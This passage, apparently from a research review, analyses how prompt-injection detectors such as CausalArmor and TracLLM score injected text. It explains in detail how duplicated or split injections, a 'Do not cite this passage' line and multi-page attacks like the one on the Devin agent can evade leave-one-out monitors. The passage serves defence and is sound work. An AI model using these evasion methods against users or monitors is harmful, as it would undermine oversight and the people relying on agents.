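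These copies test CausalArmor against duplication only if they are in separate tool results, and both in the agent's context, when the check runs. Two injected emails returned by one search share a segment, so they don't qualify. Web pages fetched separately are in different segments, but if the agent acts on the first page before opening the second, its context contains only one copy at the check. Neither paper reports how many cases had copies in separate results at that point, so the low attack success rates don't show how well the test handles duplication. Researchers could find out from records of the runs by counting the copies in context at each privileged call and comparing how often the test flagged calls with different counts.

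### How the rule treats copies and parts

If the user's request has no influence on the bank-statement call, the default rule flags every injected segment in the made-up examples from the start: the single injection at 6.8, both parts of the split injection at 4.5 each, and all six thinly spread segments at 1.0 each. It would also flag sixty segments scoring 0.1 each. Successful attacks tend to leave the request with little influence, so comparing segments with the request can be much more sensitive than using a fixed threshold such as 1.

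This sensitivity could also catch duplicated injections. Each copy scores only 0.02, which is enough to be caught if the request scores 0, but the rule misses both copies if the request scores 0.1. The result therefore depends on a difference of less than a tenth in log-probability, and the scores come from a proxy that may not match the agent that closely. Kim and colleagues' tests show that proxies can detect large shifts in influence, which is much easier than correctly ranking two values near zero.

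The request can also have a negative score, because removing it takes away the main reason to do anything other than follow the injection, which may make the malicious call more likely. If the request scored −0.05, the default rule would flag both copies, but also every harmless segment that scored 0. CausalArmor would then clean most of the context and stop the attack without distinguishing injected segments from harmless ones.

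An operator can produce the same effect deliberately by setting a margin. With the request at 0.1 and the copies at 0.02, the margin has to exceed 0.08 in total log-probability, or 0.002 per token for an output of 40 tokens. A harmless segment scoring 0.01 triggers the rule once the total margin passes 0.09. An operator couldn't reliably choose a value between 0.08 and 0.09, so a margin wide enough to catch the copies will usually flag harmless segments too. These false flags may still be acceptable. In a clean task where the request scores 5 and the tool results score about 0.1, a total margin of 0.5 flags nothing. Kim and colleagues report that raising the margin had little effect on ordinary task success.

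A margin of that size won't help much when the malicious action resembles what the user asked for. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that change the arguments of a call the user's task already needs, and consider the second kind harder to defend against. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a plumber, and two emails give the same false account number. Removing the request makes any payment much less likely, so the request might score 5 on the malicious call. Each email might score only 0.02, because the other still supplies the number. Catching the emails would take a total margin of almost 5, which would also flag many harmless tool results. A single email with the false number would be much easier to catch, because removing it would leave the model to guess the number.

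The score of 0.02 is uncertain. It came from an action whose probability was already close to 1, so a second copy could add little. CausalArmor scores the exact text, including reasoning, and even an agent that is certain to make a payment could explain it in many ways. The probability of any one wording is tiny, which leaves much more room for an increase, and a second copy might raise the score noticeably. Copies can still mask each other if one is enough to make the agent write much the same text, but only measurements on real outputs can show how often this happens.

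### The agent's reasoning as a hidden copy

The agent's own reasoning could also mask a single injection. This is an inference from the algorithm, and Kim and colleagues don't report testing it directly. CausalArmor computes the scores before it redacts any reasoning, so when it removes the landlord's notice to measure its influence, the agent's earlier reasoning stays in the context. In the banking example, that reasoning already repeats the demand and the account to be paid. The test never removes this second copy of the injection because it isn't an untrusted segment.

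Reasoning from the same turn as the proposed call is less of a problem, because it is part of the output being scored. If the notice prompted the agent to write that it must make a payment, removing the notice makes that sentence less likely, and the test attributes the difference to the notice. The risk comes from reasoning in earlier turns, for example when the agent decides to pay, looks up an account number and only then proposes the payment.

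The redaction experiment shows that such notes can be enough to cause the action. Undefended attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time on average across the nine combinations of agent and attack that Kim and colleagues ran on AgentDojo. The difference between 1.75% and 0.29% is about a seventh of that, so in roughly one in seven otherwise successful attacks, the agent seems to have repeated the malicious action from its own notes after the rewriting model had cleaned the flagged segments.

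But the same experiment suggests that hidden copies rarely prevent detection on this benchmark. CausalArmor redacts reasoning only after it has flagged something, so any attack it misses completely must be among the 0.29% that still succeed. Even if it missed all of these, they would be less than 3% of otherwise successful attacks. One reason may be that the agent's notes repeat only part of the injection. Also, when the user's request has almost no influence, even a small remaining influence from the injection is enough for a flag.

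Longer tasks give the agent more time to restate an injection. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested length-normalised leave-one-out on recorded agent runs in which annotators, with help from language models, had marked the main cause of an action. The method ranked the marked cause first for 60.2% of the 231 unsafe actions from AgentDojo. Across all the unsafe actions, including those from two other sources, it did so 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but 36.8% of the time when other steps came between them.

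Chen and colleagues ranked every earlier step, including the agent's own, while CausalArmor only tests whether an outside segment has more influence than the request, so their figures aren't detection rates for CausalArmor. The figures do suggest that intermediate steps take over some of the influence. On AgentDojo, the top three positions contained on average 80.4% of the steps through which the agent carried out the unsafe action, but only 23.3% of the steps that had passed the attacker's influence along. This pattern is consistent with hidden copies but doesn't prove that they cause it, because steps near the action might rank highly for other reasons.

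One possible repair is to remove the agent's later reasoning from both the full and the shortened contexts before scoring. This would stop the notes from standing in for the missing segment, but the test might lose legitimate reasons for the action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses gradual takeovers differently. After each tool result, it reruns the agent's next decision with the tool content cleaned. It combines the evidence over several neighbouring steps, so an injection doesn't have to be decisive at any one step to be detected.

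### Harmless records that supply an argument

A harmless segment can have high influence on a malicious call because it contains something that the call needs. This is also an inference, but Kim and colleagues' banking example shows how it could happen. The injection asks for a payment whose description includes the account number of someone with whom the user recently had pizza, and the agent finds that number in a list of past transactions. The list is genuine. But if the test removes it, the proxy has to guess the number. With sixteen random digits, each guess has one chance in ten of being right, so the log-probability falls by

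$$16 \times \ln 10 \approx 37$$

An injection scoring 6.8 has much less influence by this measure, even though it is the reason for the payment. If CausalArmor flags both segments, the only harm is that the list is rewritten unnecessarily. If two copies of the injection mask each other, CausalArmor may flag only the list.

CausalArmor would then rewrite the transaction list and redact the agent's reasoning from that point on. Both copies of the injection would remain, along with any reasoning the agent wrote between reading them and opening the list. The agent would choose again, and the system would execute its new choice without another test. The rewriting model might delete the account number as irrelevant to the user's request, which would block this payment. Otherwise the attack could succeed despite the alarm, because CausalArmor flagged the wrong segment. The same two errors occurred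 in the regression data of Hawkins, Bradu and Kass, where clustered bad points went undetected and good points looked like outliers.

The same error can occur on clean tasks, since an invoice the user wants paid may influence the exact call more than the request does. The rewriting model should keep the account number, which the request makes relevant, so the error usually causes only a delay. But any mistake in rewriting can spoil a legitimate payment. This may explain part of the fall in ordinary task success on the stronger agents, though Kim and colleagues don't break down the lost tasks by cause.

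### What the safety bound assumes

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose an agent makes *T* decisions and could take any of *M* malicious actions at each. Then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T\,M\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

The quantity β measures how strongly the agent favors the user's intended action when the cleaned segments are removed, as the smallest gap in log-probability between that action and any malicious one. γ measures the effect of putting the cleaned text back, and is positive if that text supports the intended action more than it supports any malicious one.

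The proof adds the two gaps to show that, after cleaning, the intended action's log-probability exceeds each malicious action's by at least β + γ. Since the intended action's probability is at most 1, each malicious action has a probability of at most e^−(β+γ). Summing these limits over the malicious actions and the decisions gives the bound. With ten decisions, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the chance of a successful attack is at most about 0.2%. With β + γ = 3, the formula gives about 2.5, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

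The bound depends on successful detection, because β is calculated with only the cleaned segments removed. Any copy that the test missed is still in the context. Suppose CausalArmor cleans one of two copies and the malicious action keeps a probability of 0.90. The intended action can then have a probability of at most 0.10, so β is at most

$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx -2.2$$

The proof requires β to be positive, so it doesn't apply here. If the test misses both copies, γ cannot be positive either, because there is no cleaned text to add back and so no effect on any action. Kim and colleagues support their assumptions with evidence from ordinary tasks without attacks and from segments that CausalArmor flagged and cleaned, which doesn't cover injections that CausalArmor misses.

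CausalArmor's flagging rule also caps the normalised influence of each unflagged segment at the request's influence minus the margin. But it doesn't limit the joint influence of several segments, so two copies can still pass together.

Limiting joint influence would require a test that removes several segments at once. Kim and colleagues suggest such group-based tests, including approximations to Shapley values, as future work for handling attackers who spread influence very thinly. However, two copies of an ordinary instruction could already make these tests necessary.

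## TracLLM: tracing five copies of one injected instruction

CausalArmor's published tests don't separate duplicated injections from single ones, but an earlier question-answering experiment tested duplicates specifically. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted one malicious instruction five times into long documents and compared how well several methods identified the passages that caused the wrong answer. Leave-one-out did far worse than every other method that reruns the model on part of the context.

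### Five insertions and five guesses

Wang and colleagues took 100 documents from each of three collections: MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that take several steps), whose documents average about 11,000 words; NarrativeQA (stories), about 18,000; and QMSum (meeting transcripts), about 11,000. They cut the documents into 100-word passages, so a typical document had more than a hundred. The instruction, which they inserted at five random places, told the model to give a particular wrong answer to the question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the question, and each method then returned the five passages it scored highest.

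Each pair in the table gives precision (the share of returned passages that were malicious) and then recall (the share of malicious passages that the method returned). An "order" is one random sequence used to estimate Shapley values.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Seconds per answer (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 192 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 4 |
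| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 411 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 404 |

On average, about one of the five passages that leave-one-out returned was malicious, so an investigator who deleted those five passages would usually leave most of the copies in place. Random guessing would do worse, with a precision of about 0.05 on MuSiQue. Wang and colleagues measured the fall in probability instead of log-probability, but this doesn't change the ranking, which depends only on how likely the answer remains without each passage.

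The reverse procedure is to score each passage alone, by giving the model the question and that passage and measuring the probability of the wrong answer. Copies can't mask one another because they never appear together, and each pass is quick because the context is only 100 words long. For this attack, this method was the simplest and matched the best ones in about a hundredth of the time.

The recall figures look lower than they should because a passage counts as malicious if it contains any part of an inserted instruction, and some instructions were split between passages. The precision and recall imply that the five insertions touched about six passages on average, so a method that returns only five passages can't reach a recall much above 0.8 or 0.9.

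Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false texts in the database a question-answering system searches. Each context contained 50 retrieved texts, and the attacker had planted five for each question. Any one of the five was generally enough to produce the wrong answer. Leave-one-out had a precision of 0.24 on Natural Questions, 0.27 on HotpotQA and 0.34 on MS MARCO. On the same three question sets, scoring each text alone reached 0.87, 0.77 and 0.75, and TracLLM reached 0.89, 0.80 and 0.78. Recall was almost identical to precision throughout.

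TracLLM also reports a test in which the model was asked to name the passages behind its answer. GPT-4o did this fairly well on PoisonedRAG, with a precision of 0.88 on Natural Questions, but precision fell to 0.50 when the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each false text. Methods that compare probabilities avoid this weakness because they don't rely on the model to report its sources.

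### How far the result supports masking

The experiment doesn't show how ordinary leave-one-out performs on the same documents with a single copy of the instruction, which would be a useful comparison. Wang and colleagues tested one, three and five copies, but only for TracLLM and for scoring each passage alone. With one copy, these had a recall of 0.93 and 0.84 on the long documents. A separate test doesn't provide the comparison either, because it used leave-one-out inside TracLLM's search, where it removes whole groups of passages. That test found that no single way of scoring the groups was always best.

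Leave-one-out would probably do well with only one copy. Without any injection, the model gave the attacker's answer in none of the documents, so deleting the single copy should make that answer much less likely. The other methods in the table use the same model's probabilities and find most of the copies, which suggests that those probabilities contain the needed information and that leave-one-out measures them in the wrong contexts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' success with single injections, using ContextCite, also supports this expectation.

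The models are a more serious limitation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dates from 2024 and is small by current standards. Wang and colleagues repeated the document test on Qwen-2-7B, GLM-4-9B and Gemma-3-1B, where leave-one-out's precision ranged from 0.15 to 0.36, but these models are also small and old. A current model might ignore the instruction, or treat its fifth appearance as a sign of an attack. But if it follows the instruction, and would also follow it from any single copy, the upper limit derived earlier for a copy's leave-one-out score applies whatever the model's size.

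### What Shapley values give to copies and parts

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group among its members. Here the members are the *n* texts in the context, and *v*(*R*) is the value of a context that contains only the texts in the set *R*, for example the probability of the wrong answer. The Shapley value of text *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big]$$

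where *N* is the full set of texts. The bracket is the change in value when text *i* joins the texts in *R*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those texts come before *i*. So we can imagine adding the texts to an empty context in a random order, recording how much each one changes the value when it arrives, and averaging over all orders.

The Shapley value averages a text's contribution over every position in which it could be added. Leave-one-out measures only the contribution when the text is added last, and scoring the text alone measures only the contribution when it is added first.

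Wang and colleagues analyse two idealised cases, in which a context has a value of 1 if it produces the bad output and 0 if it doesn't. In what they call an existence game, any one of *m* malicious texts is enough to produce that output. When texts are added in random order, the first malicious one raises the value from 0 to 1 and the rest add nothing. Each is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/*m*. In a unanimity game, all *m* texts are necessary, so the last malicious one added raises the value from 0 to 1, and each again has a Shapley value of 1/*m*. Harmless texts score 0 in both games.

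For two or more malicious texts, the scores are:

| Method | Any one of *m* is enough | All *m* are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Each text alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/*m* | 1/*m* |

Leave-one-out and scoring texts individually each fail completely in one of the two cases, while Shapley values rank the malicious texts above the harmless ones in both. The opening two-email example shows the same thing with log-probabilities. The first copy adds 6.80 and the second adds 0.02, so each has a Shapley value of 3.41. In the split injection, the first part adds 2.30 and the second adds 4.50, for an average of 3.40.

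The ranking still works with any number of copies, but a fixed alarm threshold can fail. Suppose a defence flags any text that scores above 0.15. Six copies score 0.17 each and are flagged, while seven score 0.14 each and are not, although seven copies are at least as dangerous as six. The score falls more slowly than in the regression example, where a third bad point cut Cook's distance to a fifth of its value, but an attacker who can keep adding copies will still get below any fixed threshold.

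Shapley values also don't show how many texts a defender must remove to stop the attack. If any *k* of the *m* texts are enough for it to succeed, the *k*th text added makes the difference, and each text scores 1/*m* whatever the value of *k*. Five copies and five necessary parts therefore both score 0.2 per text, although their minimum removal sizes are 5 and 1.

### Why a few random orders miss some copies

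Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of passages, which is infeasible for a hundred passages. The usual solution is to sample random orders of the passages. Each order takes about one model evaluation per passage, so 20 orders on a document of 112 passages take more than 2,000 evaluations.

The idealised case explains why five orders weren't enough in the experiment. In each order, only the first copy to arrive gets any credit. With five copies and five orders, the expected number of copies that get credit at least once is

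$$5\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^5\right) \approx 3.4$$

Finding 3.4 of the five copies and filling the other places with harmless passages gives a precision of 0.67. The measured values with five orders were 0.68, 0.71 and 0.79. With 20 orders, the expected number of copies found rises to 4.9, which gives a precision of 0.99, and the measured values were between 0.93 and 0.98. The real documents don't fit the idealised game perfectly, since some instructions were cut in two, but most of the error with five orders seems to come from copies that never came first.

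ContextCite, which fits its weights to random deletions, has a similar difficulty. If every deletion keeps or drops each passage with equal probability, a copy makes a difference only when all the other copies happen to be missing. With five copies, this happens in one deletion out of 16. In the idealised game the copy's weight is therefore 1/16, and in general it is

$$\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}$$

This shrinks much faster than 1/*m*. Ten copies would have weights of about 0.002 each, compared with Shapley values of 0.1. ContextCite's fitting procedure also pushes small weights towards zero to keep the explanation short, so some copies may get no weight at all. Wang and colleagues ran it with 500 deletions, and a given copy's four duplicates would all be missing in about 31 of them. With the default of 64 deletions, that would happen in only about four.

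### Searching groups instead of single passages

TracLLM reduces the computation needed for Shapley values by scoring groups of passages. It repeatedly halves the document until it has more than *K* groups, where *K* is the number of passages it has to return. With 112 passages and *K* = 5, this gives eight groups of 14. TracLLM then scores each group, keeps the best five and splits each of them in half. It repeats these steps until every group is a single passage.

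No round involves more than ten groups, and the contexts become shorter as TracLLM discards passages. This let it match Shapley values with 20 orders on MuSiQue in 404 seconds instead of 1,876. The advantage grows with context length. On a 40,000-word context, the Shapley method took 18 times as long, while with only 50 retrieved texts, TracLLM saved about half the time. Grouping can also help with duplication directly, since copies in the same group enter and leave the context together.

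TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, rather than its contributions over all the sampled orders. Wang and colleagues introduced this for facts that are useful only in combination, where many orders give no information about a given fact, but it helps with copies too. If five copies are in separate groups, each arrives first in about four orders out of 20. The average of its four largest contributions is then close to 1, instead of the 0.2 from averaging all 20. With ten copies in separate groups, each arrives first about twice, and the average of the four largest is about 0.5.

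So this change delays the threshold problem without removing it. Keeping only the largest contributions also turns random variation in a harmless group's score into an upward bias, though that matters less for ranking than it would for an alarm. On PoisonedRAG, keeping only the largest contributions raised TracLLM's precision from 0.78 to 0.90 in the best case, when it used Shapley values alone.

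The full version runs the search three times, scoring groups by Shapley values, by leave-one-out and by each group alone. It then doubles the leave-one-out score and takes the highest of the three as the passage's final score. This combination is sensible because, in the table of idealised cases, copies score highly alone and necessary parts score highly under leave-one-out. Wang and colleagues also tested cases where two texts cause the wrong answer only together. TracLLM found most of these texts, while scoring each text alone missed most of them.

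### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values returns every responsible text in either of the two idealised games, as long as *K* is at least the number of responsible texts. A group with no responsible text never changes the output, so its Shapley value is exactly 0. If a group has at least one, adding it changes the output in some ordering of the groups, which makes its value positive. At most *K* groups contain a responsible text, so the search never discards one of them.

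The TracLLM paper concludes that an attacker would struggle to make malicious texts effective and also hide them from TracLLM. This is an attractive property, since masking under leave-one-out is worst for strong injections. But the proof assumes exact Shapley values, while TracLLM estimates them from 20 orders. The proof also assumes either that any one text is enough to produce the output or that all of them are needed.

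Between those extremes, grouping can hide a responsible text. Suppose any three of four texts are enough to cause the bad output, and three of them fall in one group while the fourth is in another. The group of three always produces the bad output by itself and the fourth text never does, so the fourth text's group scores 0 and the search may discard it. Here the mistake is harmless, because the fourth text can't cause the bad output once the other three are removed. But the guarantee doesn't cover every way texts can combine, and Wang and colleagues don't describe any attack designed to evade the search.

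An attacker can also insert more than *K* copies. For this case, Wang and colleagues run TracLLM, remove the five passages it returns and check whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, they run TracLLM again on what remains. With ten copies in MuSiQue documents, this took 2.11 runs on average and found malicious passages with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80. Attack success fell from 79% to 1%.

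The attack failed even though a fifth of the malicious passages remained. Some were probably fragments of instructions cut at a passage boundary, which may do nothing by themselves. The stopping rule works well for a short factual answer, but it would need care with an agent, because a slightly different payment to the same attacker would count as a changed output and the search would stop too early.

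With only three copies, one run was usually enough. Removing the five returned passages cut attack success from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue, from 96% to 2% on NarrativeQA and from 88% to 0% on QMSum.

In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a medical-records agent 50 remembered examples of past tasks, including three malicious ones that taught it to delete data when a trigger phrase appeared. Across five ways of choosing the phrase, TracLLM found 98–100% of the malicious examples, and removing the five examples it selected cut attack success from 74–93% to at most 7%. This test is closer to a real agent than the document tests, though it still began with the harmful sequence of actions already identified.

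### Redundancy outside security

Leave-one-out has the same weakness when there is no attack. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them alone would earn all 14, so each has a Shapley value of 14/3 and a leave-one-out score of 0.

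They also compared leave-one-out with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents with different jobs. The rank correlation was 0.575, where 1 would mean the same order. It fell to 0 when they assumed that every agent had an identical clone. This drop follows from the assumption, because removing an agent can never change the score if its clone remains.

In one of their ordinary cases, with no copied agents, agent A had a Shapley value of 3 and agent B had 11, but their leave-one-out scores were 0 and 8. These numbers are consistent with A alone being able to earn 6 points and B alone being able to earn all 14, including the same 6. Leave-one-out would then give A a score of 0 because B could earn A's 6 points without it.

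Some evidence favors leave-one-out. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with Shapley values in teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks. They removed agents, replaced their models or improved their prompts, and found average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 between the two methods. Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens to compute. Leave-one-out worked especially well when a team had one essential member, such as the only agent that writes code.

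Agreement fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on WorkBench, a set of office tasks for which two of the five agents had the same role. Even there, the team's results differed little whichever ranking was used to choose the agents to change. People who design a team usually try to avoid redundant members, so leave-one-out may be a reasonable shortcut for them, but an attacker has an incentive to add redundancy.

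Results in retrieval are similarly mixed. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to score sentences for a question and compared leave-one-out with Shapley values, holding everything else fixed. Leave-one-out separated useful sentences from distractors almost exactly as well (both scored 0.773 on MS MARCO, where 0.5 is chance) and took about half the time.

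They then constructed an example about a change in a standard drug dose. Two sentences give the new dose and two name the official who issued it. Leave-one-out scores these four sentences between −0.1 and 0.1, the same range as irrelevant sentences about hallway lights and pharmacy stock. Their Shapley values are between 0.5 and 0.8. A fifth sentence, which cancels the old dose and has no duplicate, scores 1.2 under leave-one-out and 1.3 under Shapley. This is one example designed to make the point, but it shows how leave-one-out can do well on average on ordinary questions and still fail completely on repeated content.

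A model can also hold a copy in its weights, where deleting text from the context doesn't remove it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some of the material that later appeared in their contexts. The scores from ContextCite, TracLLM and a fast approximation to leave-one-out all fell, because the model could often answer from memory when a passage was missing. The rankings changed too, but memory may not explain the whole change, because further training can alter a model in other ways.

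Shapley values don't solve this problem. If a test never removes one of the copies, the model still produces the output when every listed text is gone, so every text scores 0 in the idealised game. A model is unlikely to have memorised an attacker's account number, but an agent's own notes could have the same effect if the test never removes them.

### Tracing a known failure

TracLLM starts from an answer that someone already knows is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user might report it, or a fact-checking system or separate attack detector might flag it. This task is much easier than CausalArmor's, because the investigator knows that something in the context is probably responsible and only has to rank the candidates. It therefore doesn't matter that each of five copies gets a fifth of the score that a single copy would.

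TracLLM also returns *K* passages whether or not the context contains an attack. With a single injected instruction and *K* = 5, its precision on the long documents was only 0.24, because most of the five passages had to be harmless. An investigator can read all five and dismiss the harmless ones, but a defence that deleted all five automatically would remove a lot of legitimate content. On a clean document, it would remove only legitimate content.

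Useful text, like the invoice in the earlier example, also scores highly. When Wang and colleagues traced ordinary answers to Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini judged that 77% of the top-ranked texts supported the answer. The attack experiments, like the earlier ones with ContextCite, don't measure how often such scores would flag a clean context.

Speed is another obstacle, although an agent's context usually has fewer segments than a long document cut into 100-word passages. Even for the twelve emails in the dental appointment example, estimating Shapley values from 20 orders would take more than 200 model evaluations, compared with CausalArmor's 14. Wang and colleagues recommend TracLLM when delay matters little, such as when investigating an attack after it has happened.

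## Injections whose parts must be read together

Leave-one-out misses a duplicated injection because each copy is enough by itself to cause the action. A split injection needs its parts to be read together, so removing any needed part should stop the action, and leave-one-out should give every part a high score. Testing each segment separately should reveal little wrong with any of them.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, one of which is fragmentation. An attack is multi-payload if it needs complementary instructions or data from several inputs. The paper warns that defences which inspect or clean inputs independently, such as PromptArmor, may miss these attacks, because a part can look harmless on its own. An attack is single-payload if one input specifies all of it, so five complete copies of an instruction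 would still be single-payload. None of the nine dimensions separates duplicated injections from single ones.

### Removing one part or keeping only one

When the agent needs every part of an injection, each part's score is close to the joint influence of the whole set, however many parts there are. Splitting an instruction into ten necessary parts instead of two therefore doesn't lower the scores, and it gives the defender ten chances to notice the injection instead of two.

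In the made-up example from the start, each of the two parts scored 4.5, not the full 6.8, because one part alone still raised the action's probability from 0.001 to 0.01. A test that reads segments alone measures exactly this remaining effect. Write σ for the rise in log-probability when a segment is the only injected one in the context. With two injected segments, removing the first is the same as keeping only the second, so

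$$\Delta_1 + \sigma_2 = \Delta_{\{1,2\}}$$

For the split injection this is 4.5 + 2.3 = 6.8, and for the duplicated one it is 0.02 + 6.8. If one segment has a low leave-one-out score, the other must have a high score when tested alone. So if a defender runs both tests on any injection in two segments, at least one score will be at least half the joint influence. This assumes that the harmless segments don't affect the action, because testing a segment alone removes them too.

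### Two texts that cause one wrong answer

Wang and colleagues use an example to explain why reading each text separately can fail. The question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text is enough to answer the question on its own.

They tested attacks with the same structure on GPT-4o-mini because it was better than their usual Llama model at reasoning over several texts. In long MuSiQue documents, one inserted text presented the wrong answer as an unrelated fact, and another told the model to reply with that fact. In the knowledge-corruption test, on Natural Questions, one planted text attributed a true claim and a false claim to different sources, and another told the model which source to use. The attacks succeeded 65% and 75% of the time, respectively.

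| Test and measure | Each text alone | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, recall | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Injection, precision | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Knowledge corruption, recall | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Knowledge corruption, precision | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Each method returned five texts when there were only about two to find, so precision couldn't go much above 0.4 and recall is more informative. Scoring each text alone found about one in seven of the malicious texts in the injection test and just over a third in the other test. The same method had matched the best methods when the documents contained five complete copies.

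The injection result may overstate the weakness. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini without its probabilities, so they measured how closely the wording of each new output matched the original answer. The attacker's answer was "No idea," and a model that reads one irrelevant passage might say something similar, in which case harmless passages would score well too. This problem doesn't apply to the knowledge-corruption test, where scoring each text by itself still missed most of the malicious texts. Recall may have been higher there because one of the two texts contained the false claim, which the model could sometimes repeat without being told to.

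The comparison gives no separate result for leave-one-out. TracLLM's high recall doesn't show how well leave-one-out works by itself, because the full method combines it with Shapley values and with scores for texts read alone. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues split each instruction across two neighbouring passages, but they averaged those results with results for unsplit instructions and ran leave-one-out only on groups of passages. The arithmetic implies that leave-one-out should find both texts, but these experiments don't test that prediction.

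An instruction can also be split by accident. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which describes a prompt-injection monitor, compares several ways of locating influential text, including scoring each text alone. The alternatives to its own method were less consistent across datasets, which the paper attributes to fixed segment boundaries that may cut an instruction in two. Such a cut should harm leave-one-out less, since the model still needs both halves to follow the instruction.

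### Removing a fragment from a working attack

Lee and colleagues tested removal more directly, using agents that work with email, GitHub and Slack. They took attacks that had already succeeded, each with two fragments and a cue telling the agent to combine them. They replaced one or both fragments with neutral text of the same length and ran each altered attack three times. No attack succeeded when both fragments were replaced. The table gives the percentage that still succeeded when only the first or only the second fragment was replaced.

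| Environment | GPT-5.1 | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 15.0 / 0.0 | 4.8 / 6.3 | 29.3 / 0.0 | 24.0 / 5.3 |
| GitHub | 3.5 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 3.2 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 10.0 / 1.7 |
| Slack | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.1 / 0.0 | 23.1 / 0.0 | 2.4 / 0.0 |

In every case, removing one fragment stopped at least 70% of the attacks, and usually far more, as leave-one-out requires. The true effect of removal is probably a little smaller, because Lee and colleagues selected attacks that had worked before and don't report rerunning them unaltered. Some might have failed on a second attempt even with both fragments in place.

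The attacks that survived are harder to interpret because the averages fit two explanations, or a mixture of them. A 29.3% success rate could mean that every attack kept a 29.3% chance of success, in which case the missing fragment would have an influence of roughly 1.2. It could also mean that 29.3% of the attacks worked every time without that fragment and the rest never did, in which case the fragment was redundant in the surviving attacks and would score close to 0 in them.

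If the second fragment is enough by itself, leave-one-out misses the first, but removing the second still stops the attack. Leave-one-out misses both only if the attack still works whichever fragment is removed. The smaller number in each pair is an upper limit on how often this can happen. That limit is 13.0% for Gemma-4-31B on GitHub and at most 5.3% in the other eleven combinations. These limits are only a rough guide to a leave-one-out defence's detection rate, because they count attacks that succeeded by any route, while the defence scores one exact output.

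The second fragment usually mattered more. Averaged over the twelve combinations, attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time when only the second fragment was left and 2.5% of the time when only the first was left. A defence might therefore detect many of these attacks but locate only one of the two fragments.

### Fragments in separate tool results

In the removal experiment, both fragments were in the same retrieved content. If that content came from one tool call, the fragments would amount to a single injection for CausalArmor, because it would treat the content as one segment and remove both fragments together.

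Lee and colleagues also placed the fragments in separate tool results. Averaged over seven models, 40.7% of attacks succeeded with about 8,000 tokens of added text and 47.6% with about 16,000. No attacks worked on GPT-5.6-Luna at either length, while 96.3% worked on Ministral-3-14B at the longer length. An attacker can therefore split an instruction across segments and still succeed against some models, but these figures don't show whether a removal test would catch such an attack.

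Each fragment appeared three times within its own tool result. Removing a whole result removes all three copies, so if the agent needs both fragments, each result should still score highly. When sentences are removed one at a time, the attack combines splitting with duplication, and each copy could score close to 0 because two others remain.

The cue might still reveal the attack, because it appeared only once. If the agent needs the cue, removing the sentence that contains it would stop the attack, so leave-one-out would detect the attack but not identify any copy of the fragments. But the published removals always kept the cue, so they don't show whether the attack works without it.

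The agent's own notes could also turn a split injection into a duplicated one. The agent has to combine the parts to follow the instruction, and if it writes down the combined instruction in an earlier turn, that note becomes a hidden copy, as in CausalArmor's banking example. This is an inference from how the test works, and Lee and colleagues did not run a leave-one-out defence against their attacks.

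### Whether an attack needs one decisive trigger

Leave-one-out does not require the causal bottleneck that Kim and colleagues expect in every successful attack, because the influence does not have to come from a single piece of text. When GPT-5.1 worked in Slack, every attack failed if either fragment was removed, so both were necessary.

Some attacks in several parts have a separate trigger for each action. Chang and colleagues describe a documented attack on Devin, a coding agent. One web page led Devin to start a local web server that exposed its files and to visit a second page. The second page led it to open that server to the internet and leak the address. The attack is multi-payload because it needs both pages in full. Even so, the first page should score highly when Devin starts the server, and the second when Devin opens it to the internet. The first page may no longer score highly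 at that later step, because the context already shows a running server, but cleaning the second page alone could still prevent the leak.

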